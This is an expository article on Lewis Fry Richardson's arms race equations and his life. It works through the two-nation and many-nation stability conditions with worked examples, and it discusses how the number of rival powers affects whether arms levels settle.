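# Arms races among more than two parties: Richardson's equations for many nations, alliances and AI developers

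## The two-nation arms race equations

An arms race is a lasting rivalry in which hostile powers build up weapons in response to one another. The best-known mathematical model of one is a pair of equations by Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist, meteorologist and Quaker pacifist. In his model, each nation adds arms in proportion to what its rival already holds, and slows down in proportion to the burden of its own arms. It also arms or disarms for reasons unrelated to either side's current weapons. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, compares the equations to supply and demand in economics, because most later analysts of arms races have thought in terms of them, including many who reject them. Richardson later extended the equations to any number of nations, but the two-nation case already contains nearly every idea he needed.

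### Richardson and his books

In 1916 Richardson left his post at the Meteorological Office to drive ambulances in France for the Friends' Ambulance Unit, a Quaker volunteer service. During his rest periods there, he worked on a method for calculating the weather and an essay on the causes of war. The essay baffled his comrades. Nautilus' *Cloudy With a Chance of War* (2014) quotes a friend in the unit who remembered him saying "let x be the will to hate", and who added, "It beat me!"

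According to *Richardson, Lewis Fry* (Ashford, 2004), Richardson had no publisher for the essay and paid for its printing himself in 1919, under the title *Mathematical Psychology of War*. Google Arts & Culture puts the print run at 300 copies. He dedicated it to the men of his ambulance convoy, "in whose company this essay was mainly written" (Gleditsch, 2020, *Lewis Fry Richardson*). The essay already contained the central postulate that the rate at which one nation's warlike activity grows depends on its opponent's current activity.

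He then left the topic for some fifteen years and worked on turbulence and the psychology of perception. The failure of the Geneva disarmament conference brought him back to it in 1935. That year he set out his equations in a letter to *Nature*, which Time magazine found curious enough to report, including the calculus. He published a monograph, *Generalized Foreign Politics*, in June 1939. He retired early, in 1940, to work on war full time, and by 1945 he had a 500-page book that no publisher would take, as Rapoport and Ashford relate in their encyclopedia articles on Richardson. He split it into *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels*, which holds his data on wars and other killings, and *Arms and Insecurity*, which holds the theory of arms races, and issued both on microfilm at his own expense. The printed editions came out in 1960, seven years after his death, and Körner (2014) notes in *Richardson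 on war* that even then they needed a subsidy.

### What each term means

Call the two nations A and B, and let x and y stand for the arms they hold at time t. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

The left-hand side, dx/dt, is the rate at which A's arms are changing. If x is A's military budget in billions and t is in years, dx/dt is how many billions A adds to its budget per year. The three terms on the right-hand side raise or lower this rate.

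The term ky is A's reaction to B. The reaction coefficient k is the rate at which A adds arms for each unit that B holds. If k is 0.4 per year and B has ten units, fear of B adds four units a year to A's arsenal. Richardson called k and l "defence coefficients", which fits his view that those who arm usually see it as defensive.

The term −αx represents the drag from A's own arms, where the fatigue coefficient α measures how strongly cost and weariness slow further buildup. This term has the least settled meaning. Smith points out that α could equally be the speed at which a government moves towards its desired level of arms, or bureaucratic inertia. The algebra is identical in each case, but we need to know which interpretation is intended to judge whether an estimate of α is sensible.

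The grievance term, g, is the part of A's arming that does not depend on anyone's current arms. B's equation uses l, β and h in place of k, α and g. *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?* (Richardson, 1951) describes g and h as feelings "not about arms but about the treaty-situation", which may have either sign. For example, g is positive if A has a lost province to recover and negative if A is contented.

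If both nations scrap all their weapons at once, so that x = y = 0, the equations reduce to dx/dt = g and dy/dt = h, and both nations immediately start to rearm if their grievances are positive. Unilateral disarmament does not last either, because a nation with no arms still reacts to its neighbour's. In these equations, disarmament is permanent only if both nations disarm and are also satisfied, meaning that g and h are zero.

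The letters x and y could stand for budgets, warships or warheads, and A and B for states or coalitions. This flexibility let the model spread to many fields but also made it hard to measure and test. Richardson thought it instructive to treat large groups of people as deterministic, provided one remembers that the result is "a caricature".

### The balance point and when it holds

Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides equal zero. For A that means αx = ky + g: fatigue exactly cancels reaction plus grievance. For B it means βy = lx + h. Solve the second equation for y, put the result into the first, and collect the terms in x:

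(αβ − kl) x = βg + kh

So the balance point is

x₀ = (βg + kh) / (αβ − kl), y₀ = (αh + lg) / (αβ − kl)

As long as αβ and kl differ there is exactly one such point. Whether the two nations ever get there is a separate matter, and it turns on the quantity in the denominator. The race is stable, meaning that arms settle at fixed values from any starting point, when

αβ > kl

To see why, suppose A acquires one extra unit of arms and keeps it. B arms until its own fatigue cancels the new provocation, which takes l/β extra units. A responds in the same way, adding k/α units for each of B's, so one full round leads A to add a further kl/αβ units. If that ratio is below one, each round adds less than the last and the total is finite. If it is above one, each round adds more than the last, and nothing in the equations stops the growth.

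The condition involves products, so how strongly one nation reacts to the other doesn't alone determine whether the race is stable. With both fatigue coefficients at 1, a race between a highly reactive A (k = 2) and a weakly reactive B (l = 0.3) is stable, since kl = 0.6 is less than 1. The grievances g and h don't appear in the condition, so they shift the balance point but don't affect whether it is stable. Rapoport found this result considerably more interesting than Richardson's attempts to fit the equations to data.

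Richardson also tried a version in which each nation reacts to the gap between the two arsenals, K(y − x), instead of to the size of the rival's arsenal. The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* show that this adds K to A's fatigue coefficient and L to B's, so the stability condition becomes (α + K)(β + L) > KL, which always holds. Rivalry alone would therefore never produce a runaway arms race. Richardson concluded that rivalry could not be the full explanation, "because arms races do occur", and kept fear of the other side's absolute level of arms as the main driver in the model.

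### One race that settles and one that does not

Two identical nations with α = β = 1 and g = h = 1 would each settle at one unit of arms if neither reacted to the other, because fatigue cancels grievance at that level. If they react to each other with k = l = 0.4, the product kl is 0.16, well under αβ = 1. Mutual fear then raises both arsenals by two-thirds before they level off at the balance point of 1.4/0.84, or about 1.67 units each.

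Raise the reaction coefficients to 1.2 and leave everything else alone. Now kl is 1.44, which exceeds 1, and the race runs away: arms grow without limit. If both nations start from nothing, each one's arsenal develops like this:

| Years from the start | k = l = 0.4 | k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.58 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 1.66 | 31.9 |
| 20 | 1.67 | 268 |

The formula still gives a balance point for the second race, at 2.2/(−0.44), or −5 units each. Because a negative arsenal seems absurd, Richardson reinterpreted x as threats minus co-operation, measured in practice as A's defence budget minus its exports to B. When x and y are both negative, each nation exports more to the other than it spends on defence.

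When the balance point is unstable, the nations' starting levels of arms determine whether they disarm or race. For example, if k and l stay at 1.2 but grievances are negative, with g = h = −1, neither nation wants anything from the other and the balance point is +5 units each. If both start at 4, their arms fall past zero and turn into co-operation that keeps growing. If both start at 6, an arms race begins even though neither has any aggressive intent. Richardson suspected that much of what governments denounce as aggression in each other is only this kind of defensiveness, and that they mistake k and l for g and h.

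### The armament matrix and its dominant eigenvalue

For more than two nations the αβ > kl test is no longer enough, and a more general tool has to replace it. It is easiest to meet in the two-nation case. Write the coefficients in a table, with a row for each nation that does the arming and a column for each nation whose arms affect it:

| | A's arms | B's arms |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on A's arming | −α | k |
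| Effect on B's arming | l | −β |

The armament matrix has the negatives of the fatigue coefficients on its diagonal and the reaction coefficients everywhere else. It leaves out the grievances because they do not affect stability.

Next, measure each arsenal by its distance from the balance point, X = x − x₀ and Y = y − y₀. The grievance terms then cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − αX and dY/dt = lX − βY. For identical nations, add the two equations together and then subtract one from the other:

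d(X + Y)/dt = (k − α)(X + Y)

d(X − Y)/dt = −(k + α)(X − Y)

The equations separate into two patterns, the two nations' total arms and the gap between them, and each grows or shrinks at its own fixed rate, independently of the other. These rates are the eigenvalues of the matrix. In the settling race above, they are −0.6 and −1.4 per year, so any disturbance dies away. In the runaway race, they are +0.2 and −2.2 per year. The gap still closes quickly. If A starts with 3 units and B with none, the difference falls to about 0.3 after a year. Meanwhile, the total's distance from its balance point grows by a factor of about 1.22 every year. The fastest-growing pattern eventually outweighs the other, so stability depends only on the largest rate, called the dominant eigenvalue. The race is stable when this eigenvalue is negative and runs away when it is positive.

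Unequal nations need one more step. Look for a pattern in which both distances grow at the same rate λ, so that their proportions never change. Then (λ + α)X = kY and (λ + β)Y = lX, and multiplying the two gives

(λ + α)(λ + β) = kl

The larger solution is the dominant eigenvalue:

λ = ½ [ −(α + β) + √((α − β)² + 4kl) ]

It is negative exactly when αβ > kl, so the new test and the old one agree.

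Richardson's best-known evidence is, in effect, a measurement of this number. He took the defence budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other, assumed for simplicity that the two alliances had equal coefficients, and added the equations as above. The four budgets together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. When he plotted each year's increase against the total, the four points fell almost on a straight line with a slope of about 0.73 per year. This slope is k − α, the dominant eigenvalue, and is strongly positive. The line reaches zero growth at a total of about £195 million. The excess over that level was £4, 10, 20, 44 and 94 million in successive years, roughly doubling each year.

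The fit is striking but is weaker evidence than it looks. Rapoport objected that fitting so many adjustable coefficients to so few data points proves little. Smith adds that arms lobbies inside each country could produce the same exponential curve, as could two countries both responding to a third.

### Stability is not peace, and runaway is not war

"Stable" here means only that arms levels settle at fixed values, which may be very high. With α = β = g = h = 1 and k = l = 0.95, the race is stable and each nation ends up with 20 units, twenty times what it would hold alone. The equations don't rule out war between two nations in such a balance, and Smith warns against confusing the stability of an arms race with strategic stability, a phrase that has many meanings. An observer inside a race can also have trouble telling whether it is stable. Starting from zero, each nation in this stable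 race has 7.9 units after ten years, compared with 10.5 in a runaway race with k = l = 1.01.

Runaway also describes the level of arms, not the outbreak of war. Richardson thought that exponential growth could end in war, but in principle it could also end in bankruptcy or a change in government policy. He noted that many conflicts began without an arms race. In 1951 he counted only three great arms races in history. Two had ended in war, in 1914 and 1939, and the third, the Cold War, was still going on. He declined to draw statistical conclusions from three cases. The Cold War later ended without a direct war between the superpowers.

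Richardson thought a runaway arms race could be avoided. He wrote in *Arms and Insecurity* that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The coefficients represent habits of fear and thrift, which a government can change if it notices them.

When a third nation joins the race, each government reacts to two rivals, but the burden of its own arms spending is still all that restrains it. Three nations' arms can therefore grow without limit even if every pair of them would settle at stable levels if left alone. How strong can the reactions among any number of nations be before their arms levels stop settling?

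## Equations for any number of nations and the test for stability

The arms levels of any number of nations settle if, and only if, there is some set of levels, one for each nation, at which every nation's fatigue would outweigh its reactions to all the others combined.

### One equation for each nation

Number the nations from 1 to n and write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for their arms. The system is:

dx₁/dt = −α₁x₁ + k₁₂x₂ + k₁₃x₃ + … + k₁ₙxₙ + g₁

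dx₂/dt = k₂₁x₁ − α₂x₂ + k₂₃x₃ + … + k₂ₙxₙ + g₂

⋮

dxₙ/dt = kₙ₁x₁ + kₙ₂x₂ + kₙ₃x₃ + … − αₙxₙ + gₙ

Each row is one nation's equation. The first number in a reaction coefficient's subscript marks the nation that arms, and the second marks the nation it reacts to, so k₁₂ is nation 1's reaction to nation 2. The coefficients k₁₂ and k₂₁ can be very different, since a small country may react strongly to a large neighbour that barely reacts to it.

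For n nations, the armament matrix has n rows and n columns. Counting grievances, the model has six coefficients for two nations, twelve for three and 110 for ten.

Each nation still has only one level of arms, which counts against all its rivals at once. Beckmann, Gattke and colleagues (2017), in *A critique of the Richardson equations*, point out that this assumption suits weapons better than hostility. The economist Kenneth Boulding had reinterpreted the equations as a model of hostility, which forces each party to be equally hostile to all the others.

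Before the First World War, Britain followed a rule that fits into a single row. Its policy, as Smith recalls, was to keep a fleet as large as the next two largest navies combined. If Britain closes any gap at a rate of 1 per year, its row is dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₂ + x₃, and it stops building only when its fleet equals the other two together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each rival navy also has a fatigue coefficient of 1, reacts to the British fleet at 0.4 and ignores the other rival. The armament matrix is then:

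| | British fleet | Navy 2 | Navy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on British building | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect on navy 2's building | 0.4 | −1 | 0 |
| Effect on navy 3's building | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |

Britain and either rival would be stable as a pair, since 1 × 1 is more than 1 × 0.4. Whether all three would be stable together is less obvious.

### What follows when no reaction is negative

In this matrix, and in every race Richardson had in mind, the entries off the diagonal are zero or positive because a rival's arms never lead a nation to arm less. Mathematicians call this a Metzler matrix, after the American economist Lloyd Metzler. The prices of substitute goods drive each other up much as rival arsenals do. When coffee becomes more expensive, for example, buyers switch to tea and push up its price. Šiljak (1976), in *Competitive Analysis of the Arms Race*, used this analogy to apply to arms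 races a stability theory that economists had already developed for markets.

If no reaction or grievance is negative, arms that start at or above zero never fall below zero. When a nation's arms reach zero, its fatigue term is also zero, leaving only the reactions and the grievance, which cannot push its arms lower. In the previous section's example, arms fell past zero and turned into co-operation only because the grievances were negative.

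The dominant eigenvalue of a Metzler matrix is also real. In other matrices it can be complex, so the leading pattern oscillates. Martins (2021), in *Revisiting the Arms Race Richardson's Model*, rules this out by adding the same constant to every diagonal entry, large enough to make the whole matrix positive. This raises every eigenvalue by exactly that constant and leaves the patterns of arms unchanged. By the Perron–Frobenius theorem, a standard result about such matrices, the eigenvalue of largest size is then real and its pattern has only positive entries. Subtracting the constant lowers all the eigenvalues equally, so this one still has the highest growth rate.

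For an arms race, this means the fastest-growing pattern is one in which nations arm together. If every nation reacts to every other, directly or through other nations, then in a runaway race all their arms eventually grow at the same rate and in fixed proportions. Some of the other patterns may oscillate, but the leading one outgrows them.

### Adding up each row

For five or more nations, no general formula gives the eigenvalues in terms of the coefficients. A computer can quickly find the eigenvalues numerically, but a test on the coefficients is still useful because it shows what causes instability.

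The easiest one takes the rows one at a time. A race is stable if every nation's fatigue coefficient exceeds the sum of its reaction coefficients:

αᵢ > kᵢ₁ + kᵢ₂ + … + kᵢₙ (leaving out i itself), for every nation i

To see why, we can measure each nation's arms by their distance from the balance point and pick the nation furthest away, at a distance D. Its fatigue pulls it back at a rate of αᵢD. No other nation is more than D away, so together the others push it outward at a rate of at most D times the sum of its reaction coefficients. The pull is stronger than the push, so the largest distance in the system always shrinks.

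The same sums also bound the dominant eigenvalue, which lies between the smallest and largest values of total reaction minus fatigue across the nations. Martins derives the growth of instability from these bounds, but the paper's version wrongly adds the grievance terms, which don't affect the eigenvalues.

Passing the row-sum test guarantees stability, but failing it proves nothing. In the naval example Britain fails badly, with a total reaction of 2 against a fatigue of 1. The other two pass easily, so the eigenvalue lies somewhere between −0.6 and +1, which doesn't settle the question. Adding the two rivals' equations together does. If X is the British fleet's distance from its balance point and S is the combined distance of the other two, then

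dX/dt = S − X

dS/dt = 0.8X − S

This is a two-nation race with reaction coefficients of 1 and 0.8. Their product is less than 1, so the race is stable, with a dominant eigenvalue of −1 + √0.8, or about −0.11 per year. Britain matches its rivals ship for ship, but together they add only 0.8 ships for each new British one, so each round is smaller than the last. If each rival reacted at more than 0.5, the race would grow without limit.

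### Šiljak's weights

The row-sum test has an obvious defect: its verdict depends on the units. If the Admiralty counted British ships in tonnes and everyone else's in guns, the reaction coefficients would change and a nation that had failed might now pass. The stability of the race can't depend on how anyone counts ships. The remedy is to allow any positive unit for each nation and see whether some choice lets all of them pass. Write wᵢ for the weight given to nation i. The condition becomes:

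αᵢwᵢ > kᵢ₁w₁ + kᵢ₂w₂ + … + kᵢₙwₙ (again leaving out i), for every nation i

A matrix for which such weights exist has a quasi-dominant diagonal. Šiljak takes this definition from the economist Lionel McKenzie and states that a race with a Metzler matrix is stable if and only if such weights exist. Šiljak writes the condition by columns, comparing each nation's fatigue with the reactions its own arms provoke. The row and column versions are equivalent because swapping a matrix's rows and columns leaves its eigenvalues unchanged, although the weights generally differ.

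The weights can also be read as arms levels. If each nation held wᵢ units and had no grievances, fatigue would outweigh reaction in every nation, and all of them would be disarming at the same time.

To find the weights, we can set every grievance equal to 1 and solve for the balance point. If the race is stable, arms that start from zero stay non-negative and approach this point, so none of its levels can be negative. At this point, each nation's fatigue equals its reactions plus 1, so its fatigue is larger than its reactions. The balance levels are therefore valid weights. If the solution contains a negative number or a zero, or if there is no unique solution, the race is not stable.

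For the three navies, the equations are x₁ = x₂ + x₃ + 1 and x₂ = x₃ = 0.4x₁ + 1. The solution gives weights of 15 for Britain and 7 for each rival. With these weights, fatigue exceeds reaction for every navy, by 15 to 14 for Britain and by 7 to 6 for each rival. If the rivals' reaction coefficient is 0.6 instead of 0.4, the solution is −15 for Britain and −8 for each rival, so no positive weights exist and the race grows without limit.

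### Determinants and loops

Another exact test uses determinants. It takes more work for large systems, but for three nations it gives a formula that shows what the third one adds. The test starts by reversing every sign in the armament matrix. Each group of nations then has a principal minor, which is the determinant of the matrix left after deleting every other nation's row and column. The race is stable exactly when all the principal minors are positive. Economists call these requirements the Hicks conditions. Ten nations have 1,023 principal minors, but checking ten is enough: those for nation 1 alone, nations 1 and 2, nations 1 to 3, and so on, with the nations numbered in any order.

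For three nations they are:

α₁ > 0

α₁α₂ > k₁₂k₂₁

α₁α₂α₃ > α₃k₁₂k₂₁ + α₂k₁₃k₃₁ + α₁k₂₃k₃₂ + k₁₂k₂₃k₃₁ + k₁₃k₃₂k₂₁

The middle line is Richardson's test for two nations. To interpret the last one, divide it by α₁α₂α₃:

1 > k₁₂k₂₁/(α₁α₂) + k₁₃k₃₁/(α₁α₃) + k₂₃k₃₂/(α₂α₃) + k₁₂k₂₃k₃₁/(α₁α₂α₃) + k₁₃k₃₂k₂₁/(α₁α₂α₃)

Each term is now the strength of one loop of provocation. The terms with two reaction coefficients are the ratios kl/αβ from the two-nation case, one for each pair. The terms with three coefficients are the strengths of the loop in which nation 1 reacts to nation 2, nation 2 to nation 3 and nation 3 to nation 1, and of the same loop in reverse. *Graph-Theoretic Stability Conditions for Metzler Matrices and Monotone Systems* (2019) extends this interpretation to any number of variables. If every two loops have a nation in common, as they always do with three nations and positive fatigue,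 the race is stable exactly when the loop strengths add up to less than 1.

With four nations, two loops may share no members, and the sum is then too strict a test. For example, two separate pairs, each with a loop strength of 0.6, have a total of 1.2, yet both settle.

Separate loops also explain why a popular shortcut for two equations fails for three. Textbooks often check only the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) and the determinant. With two equations, these are the sum and product of the two eigenvalues, so a negative trace and a positive determinant mean that both eigenvalues are negative. With three eigenvalues, the signs of the sum and product don't show whether all three are negative. The values −1, −1 and −1 have a negative sum and a negative product, but so do +1, +1 and −5.

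In a three-nation arms race without negative reactions, that ambiguity can arise only if some nation's fatigue coefficient is negative, meaning that its own arms lead it to acquire more. If all three coefficients are positive, the long inequality is enough by itself to establish stability. It can't hold if any pair is unstable, because that pair's term on the right would alone exceed the left-hand side.

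With four nations, checking only the signs of the trace and determinant can give the wrong answer even when every fatigue coefficient is positive. Suppose there are two unconnected rivalries, each between two nations with α = 1 and k = 1.2. Each pair's determinant is 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, so the determinant of the whole system is the product of the two, +0.19. The trace is −4. A stable race of four would have the same signs, but here all four nations' arms grow without limit. The determinant is positive only because it is the product of two negative ones.

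### Three stable pairs and an unstable triplet

Richardson noted in *Arms and Insecurity* that three nations may be unstable together even if each of the three pairs is stable. MacKay (2018) quotes the passage in *When Lanchester met Richardson*.

Take three identical nations with α = 1, a grievance of 1 and a reaction coefficient of 0.6 towards each of the others. Any two of them alone are stable, since 0.36 is less than 1, and their dominant eigenvalue is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 per year. For all three, add up the equations for their distances X, Y and Z from the balance point. Each nation's arms appear once with its own fatigue and twice as a provocation to others, so

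d(X + Y + Z)/dt = (0.6 + 0.6 − 1)(X + Y + Z) = 0.2(X + Y + Z)

The dominant eigenvalue is +0.2 and the race runs away. The gaps between the nations still close, at a rate of −1.6 per year. Starting from no arms, each nation's level develops like this:

| Years from the start | Two nations, k = 0.6 | Three nations, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 2.16 | 8.59 |
| 10 | 2.45 | 31.9 |
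| 20 | 2.50 | 268 |

The right-hand column is identical to the runaway race between two nations with k = 1.2 in the previous section, because facing two rivals at 0.6 each has the same effect here as facing one at 1.2. The three pairs contribute 0.36 each to the loop total and the two circuits round all three nations contribute 0.216 each, which makes about 1.51. The pairs alone come to 1.08, which is already too much for stability.

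Three identical parties are stable only when fatigue exceeds twice the reaction coefficient. Beckmann and colleagues mistakenly apply the two-nation condition, which requires fatigue to exceed only the reaction coefficient itself. Their example of a stable case, with fatigue of 0.1 and reaction coefficients of 0.05, is exactly on the boundary. Its dominant eigenvalue is zero, so with any positive grievance arms keep rising at a steady rate.

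An arms race can run away even if no two nations arm against each other. Suppose that nation 1 fears only nation 2, nation 2 fears only nation 3 and nation 3 fears only nation 1, with reaction coefficients of 1.2 and fatigue of 1. In every pair, one side ignores the other, so an analyst who studied the pairs separately would find no loop and no arms race. But the circuit of three has a strength of 1.2³, or about 1.73, and the system runs away at +0.2 per year.

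### Every part of a stable race is stable

The opposite case, in which an unstable pair becomes stable because a third nation joins, can't happen as long as the existing coefficients stay the same and no reaction is negative. Šiljak's weights give a short proof:

1. Suppose a race among n nations is stable. Then there are positive weights for which each nation's weighted fatigue exceeds its weighted reactions to all the others.
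2. Remove any nations you like. Each remaining nation keeps its fatigue, and the sum of its reactions loses some terms. None of those terms was negative, so the sum is no larger than before.
3. The inequalities therefore still hold, with the same weights, for the nations that remain. They form a stable race.

So a race is unstable if any subset of its nations is unstable. Richardson's remark about triplets also included a weaker form of this, that a triplet is unstable if all three of its pairs are, but one unstable pair is enough.

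A third nation that gives a runaway pair any extra reason to arm can only add to the pressure on them, however restrained it is itself. For example, the runaway pair with α = 1 and k = 1.2 has an eigenvalue of +0.2. Adding a third nation with a high fatigue coefficient of 10, and reaction coefficients of 0.1 between it and each of the other two, raises the dominant eigenvalue slightly, to about 0.202.

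However, the assumption that the old coefficients stay the same when another nation joins is a strong one. Two rivals who discover a common enemy may stop arming against each other, and the race may then settle. The rivals' weaker reactions to each other would have calmed it, since the newcomer's arms have no calming effect of their own in the equations.

A third party can stabilize an unstable pair if some reactions are negative. Beckmann and colleagues consider an "attenuator", a third party whose involvement lowers the arms of the other two, and suggest a NATO peacekeeping mission as a possible example. In their illustration, every party has a fatigue coefficient of 0.05 and every reaction coefficient has a size of 0.1, but the two rivals' reactions to the peacekeeper are negative. Without the peacekeeper, the rivals' arms would grow exponentially at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time. With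 it, arms and peacekeeping rise and fall in an endless cycle with a period of about 47 time units. Raising the peacekeeper's own fatigue coefficient to 0.06 would make the cycle die away. Because the negative reactions mean the matrix is no longer Metzler, neither the proof above nor the guarantee of a real dominant eigenvalue applies.

The smallest subset is a single nation. The equation for a nation alone is dx/dt = −αx + g, and its arms level x settles only if α is positive. Every nation in a stable race must therefore have a positive fatigue coefficient, as Šiljak also notes. The other nations can't compensate for one that lacks it, however much they restrain their own spending.

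Suppose three nations react to one another with a coefficient of only 0.1, and two have a fatigue coefficient α of 1 while the third has no fatigue. The dominant eigenvalue is about +0.022, so the arms race is a slow runaway, with arms doubling roughly every 32 years once the leading pattern takes over. The two restrained nations eventually increase their arms at the same exponential rate as the unrestrained one. A government that pays for its arms from a windfall might have close to zero fatigue for a while. If a growing arms industry also lobbies for further orders, its influence lowers α and could make it negative.

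### What straight lines leave out

All these results assume that reactions stay proportional to rivals' arms, however large those arms become. In a real race, budgets, factories and recruits run out, so reactions level off and arms can't grow without limit. Beckmann and colleagues show the effect of a ceiling in a two-party version. Each side either escalates or de-escalates in small steps, and its probability of escalating rises along an S-shaped curve as the other side's level increases. This limits the total reaction and keeps the levels within a fixed band. With their illustrative coefficients, the band runs from 7.5 to 12.5 units, and they report a stable balance point at 10.

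A ceiling can also produce more than one stable balance. If the curve in that example is steep enough, for instance if the chance of escalating goes from 12% to 88% as the rival's level rises from 9 to 11, the balance at 10 becomes unstable. Two stable ones replace it, near 7.5 and 12.5, and where the two parties start determines which one they reach. This can't happen with linear equations, which have a single balance point unless the determinant is zero. If that point is stable, every starting position leads to it.

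The number of balance points affects whether a one-off arms control treaty can have a lasting effect. In a linear race, nations that agree to cut arms drift back to their earlier levels unless the agreement changes the coefficients or the grievances. Smith reports an argument by the economists Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator that new military technologies bring increasing returns, so that each further investment buys more capability than the last. Several balance points are then possible, and a one-off treaty could move the nations from a high one to a low one, where they would stay. Increasing returns would also strengthen whoever already leads in a technology and push the others towards different means, such as terrorism.

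Šiljak raised a different objection, taken from the political scientist William Caspary, that governments care about their arms relative to their rivals' rather than the absolute amounts. He proposed a nonlinear model in which doubling everyone's arms leaves every nation's wish to arm unchanged. If the model has a balance point with positive arms, the levels stay bounded and approach fixed proportions to one another. They can't run away, just as they couldn't when Richardson let two nations react only to the gap between them. But Šiljak assumes much of this conclusion, because he has to suppose that the balance point exists, whereas in the linear model its existence follows from the coefficients.

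The linear tests still apply in all these models, but only near a balance point, where any smooth reaction curve is close to a straight line and its slope serves as the reaction coefficient. The armament matrix of these slopes shows whether the nations would return to that balance after a small disturbance. If the matrix's dominant eigenvalue is positive, they will move away from the balance, but the matrix alone can't show how far they will go or whether they will settle somewhere else.

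## How the number of rivals changes stability

If the nations in a race are all alike and each reacts in full to every other, their arms levels can settle only if the number of nations stays within a limit. Adding a nation beyond that limit makes arms levels grow indefinitely, even if no nation has become more fearful or less thrifty.

### Identical nations

Give each of n nations the same fatigue coefficient α, the same grievance g and the same reaction coefficient k towards each of the other n − 1. Adding up their distances from the balance point, as for three nations in the previous section, gives a total T that follows

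dT/dt = [(n − 1)k − α] T

The gaps between nations close at the same rate, k + α, however many nations there are. The dominant eigenvalue is therefore −α + (n − 1)k, and it is negative only while

n < 1 + α/k

Martins derives this limit, and also the level at which each nation settles below it, which is g/[α − (n − 1)k]. With α = 1, k = 0.4 and g = 1, the limit is 3.5 nations:

| Nations | Dominant eigenvalue | Level at which each settles | Level after 20 years, starting from nothing |
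|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.6 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 5 | 4.91 |
| 4 | +0.2 | none (runaway) | 268 |

With a third nation the race is still stable, but each nation's arms triple and the total rises from 3.3 units to 15. Disturbances also fade more slowly, at 0.2 per year instead of 0.6. A fifth nation would triple the growth rate of the runaway four-nation race to 0.6 per year.

Real nations differ, so Martins also drew the size of every coefficient at random, using the same distribution for fatigue and reactions. Two such nations have an even chance of being stable, because αβ is as likely to exceed kl as to fall below it. The chance falls quickly with more nations. Every part of a stable race must be stable, so if ten nations are divided into five separate pairs, they can settle only if all five pairs are stable. That caps the chance at one in 32, before counting the other pairs or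 the longer loops.

Martins concludes that no international system can stay stable with an arbitrary number of actors, and takes this as partial support for the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's view that a world with two great powers is the most stable.

### Which rivals does a government count?

Martins's result depends on each new rival provoking a full extra reaction while reactions to the old rivals stay as strong as before. For nations that differ, Martins's condition is that reactions don't vanish as more actors join. However, stability depends on a government's total reaction to all its rivals. If its reaction to each rival were divided by the square root of the number of rivals, each reaction would approach zero as more joined, but the total would still grow. Starting from k = 0.4, seven nations could then settle but eight could not.

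Whether a government's total reaction grows with the number of rivals depends on how it takes them into account. A government that expects all its rivals to attack together has reason to react to the sum of their arms, as in Richardson's equations. A government that expects to fight one enemy at a time needs only to keep up with the strongest, since whatever deters that rival should deter the weaker ones too. A government may also have limited attention or money for foreign threats, and have to divide a fixed total reaction among all its rivals. Or it may prepare for the two strongest rivals and ignore the rest.

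For identical nations with the same coefficients as before, each one's arms settle at these levels:

| What each nation reacts to | 2 nations | 3 nations | 4 nations | 10 nations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The sum of all rivals (0.4 for each) | 1.67 | 5 | runaway | runaway |
| All rivals, sharing a fixed total of 0.4 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| The strongest rival only | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
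| The two strongest rivals (0.4 for each) | 1.67 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If each nation divides a fixed total reaction K equally among its n − 1 rivals, it reacts to each one with strength K/(n − 1). The dominant eigenvalue is then (n − 1) × K/(n − 1) − α = K − α, which does not depend on the number of rivals.

When each nation reacts only to its strongest rival, the leader reacts to the runner-up and everyone else reacts to the leader. The top two are therefore in a two-nation race, which the others follow without affecting. Under this rule, three stable pairs can't make an unstable triplet, even if the nations differ. If r is each nation's ratio of reaction to fatigue, k/α, then a loop of three has strength r₁r₂r₃. The square of that is the product of the three pairs' strengths, r₁r₂, r₁r₃ and r₂r₃, so if all three pairs' strengths are below 1, the loop's strength is too. The same holds for longer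 loops.

Beckmann and colleagues propose another change, for two parties, in which each reacts to increases in the other's level instead of to the level itself. If their model is extended to n identical nations, each with a reaction r to each rival's increase, the race is stable only while (n − 1)r is below 1. With r = 0.4 the limit is again three nations. Below the limit, each nation returns to its normal level however many rivals it has. No amount of fatigue can stabilize the race above the limit.

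Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, argued that war should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two dominant powers towards many. Part of their reasoning, as Wayman (1984) summarises it in *Bipolarity and War*, was that each government must divide its attention among more powers, which makes escalating arms races of the kind Richardson modelled less likely.

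In the equations, dividing a nation's attention among more rivals doesn't by itself calm the race. Each rivalry weakens, but each nation has more of them, so its total reaction stays the same. More rivals calm the race only if the total reaction falls. This could happen if governments ignored any rival that received less than some minimum share of their attention. If the minimum were one-fifth, for example, a nation could react to five equal rivals, but a sixth rival would cut every share to one-sixth, and the nation would stop reacting to any of them. A threshold that sharp is hard to believe, though a more gradual one is plausible.

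Waltz agreed that more powers divide attention, but he expected this to cause miscalculation and so more war. Wayman's correlations, for wars among major powers between 1816 and 1965, partly support both sides. Wars were smaller when two powers dominated, but in the twentieth century they were also more likely when alliances had hardened into two camps. These findings are about war, so they can't show which way of counting rivals governments use when they arm.

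Zagare's *Multilateral Arms Races* also finds that a third state greatly adds to the structural difficulty of stopping an arms race, without assuming anything about reaction coefficients. It models the race as a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each state does better by arming whatever the others do, although all would be better off if none armed. A pause can still be rational for all three, most notably when some of them form a coalition that would gain from pausing together.

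### Britain's two-power standard

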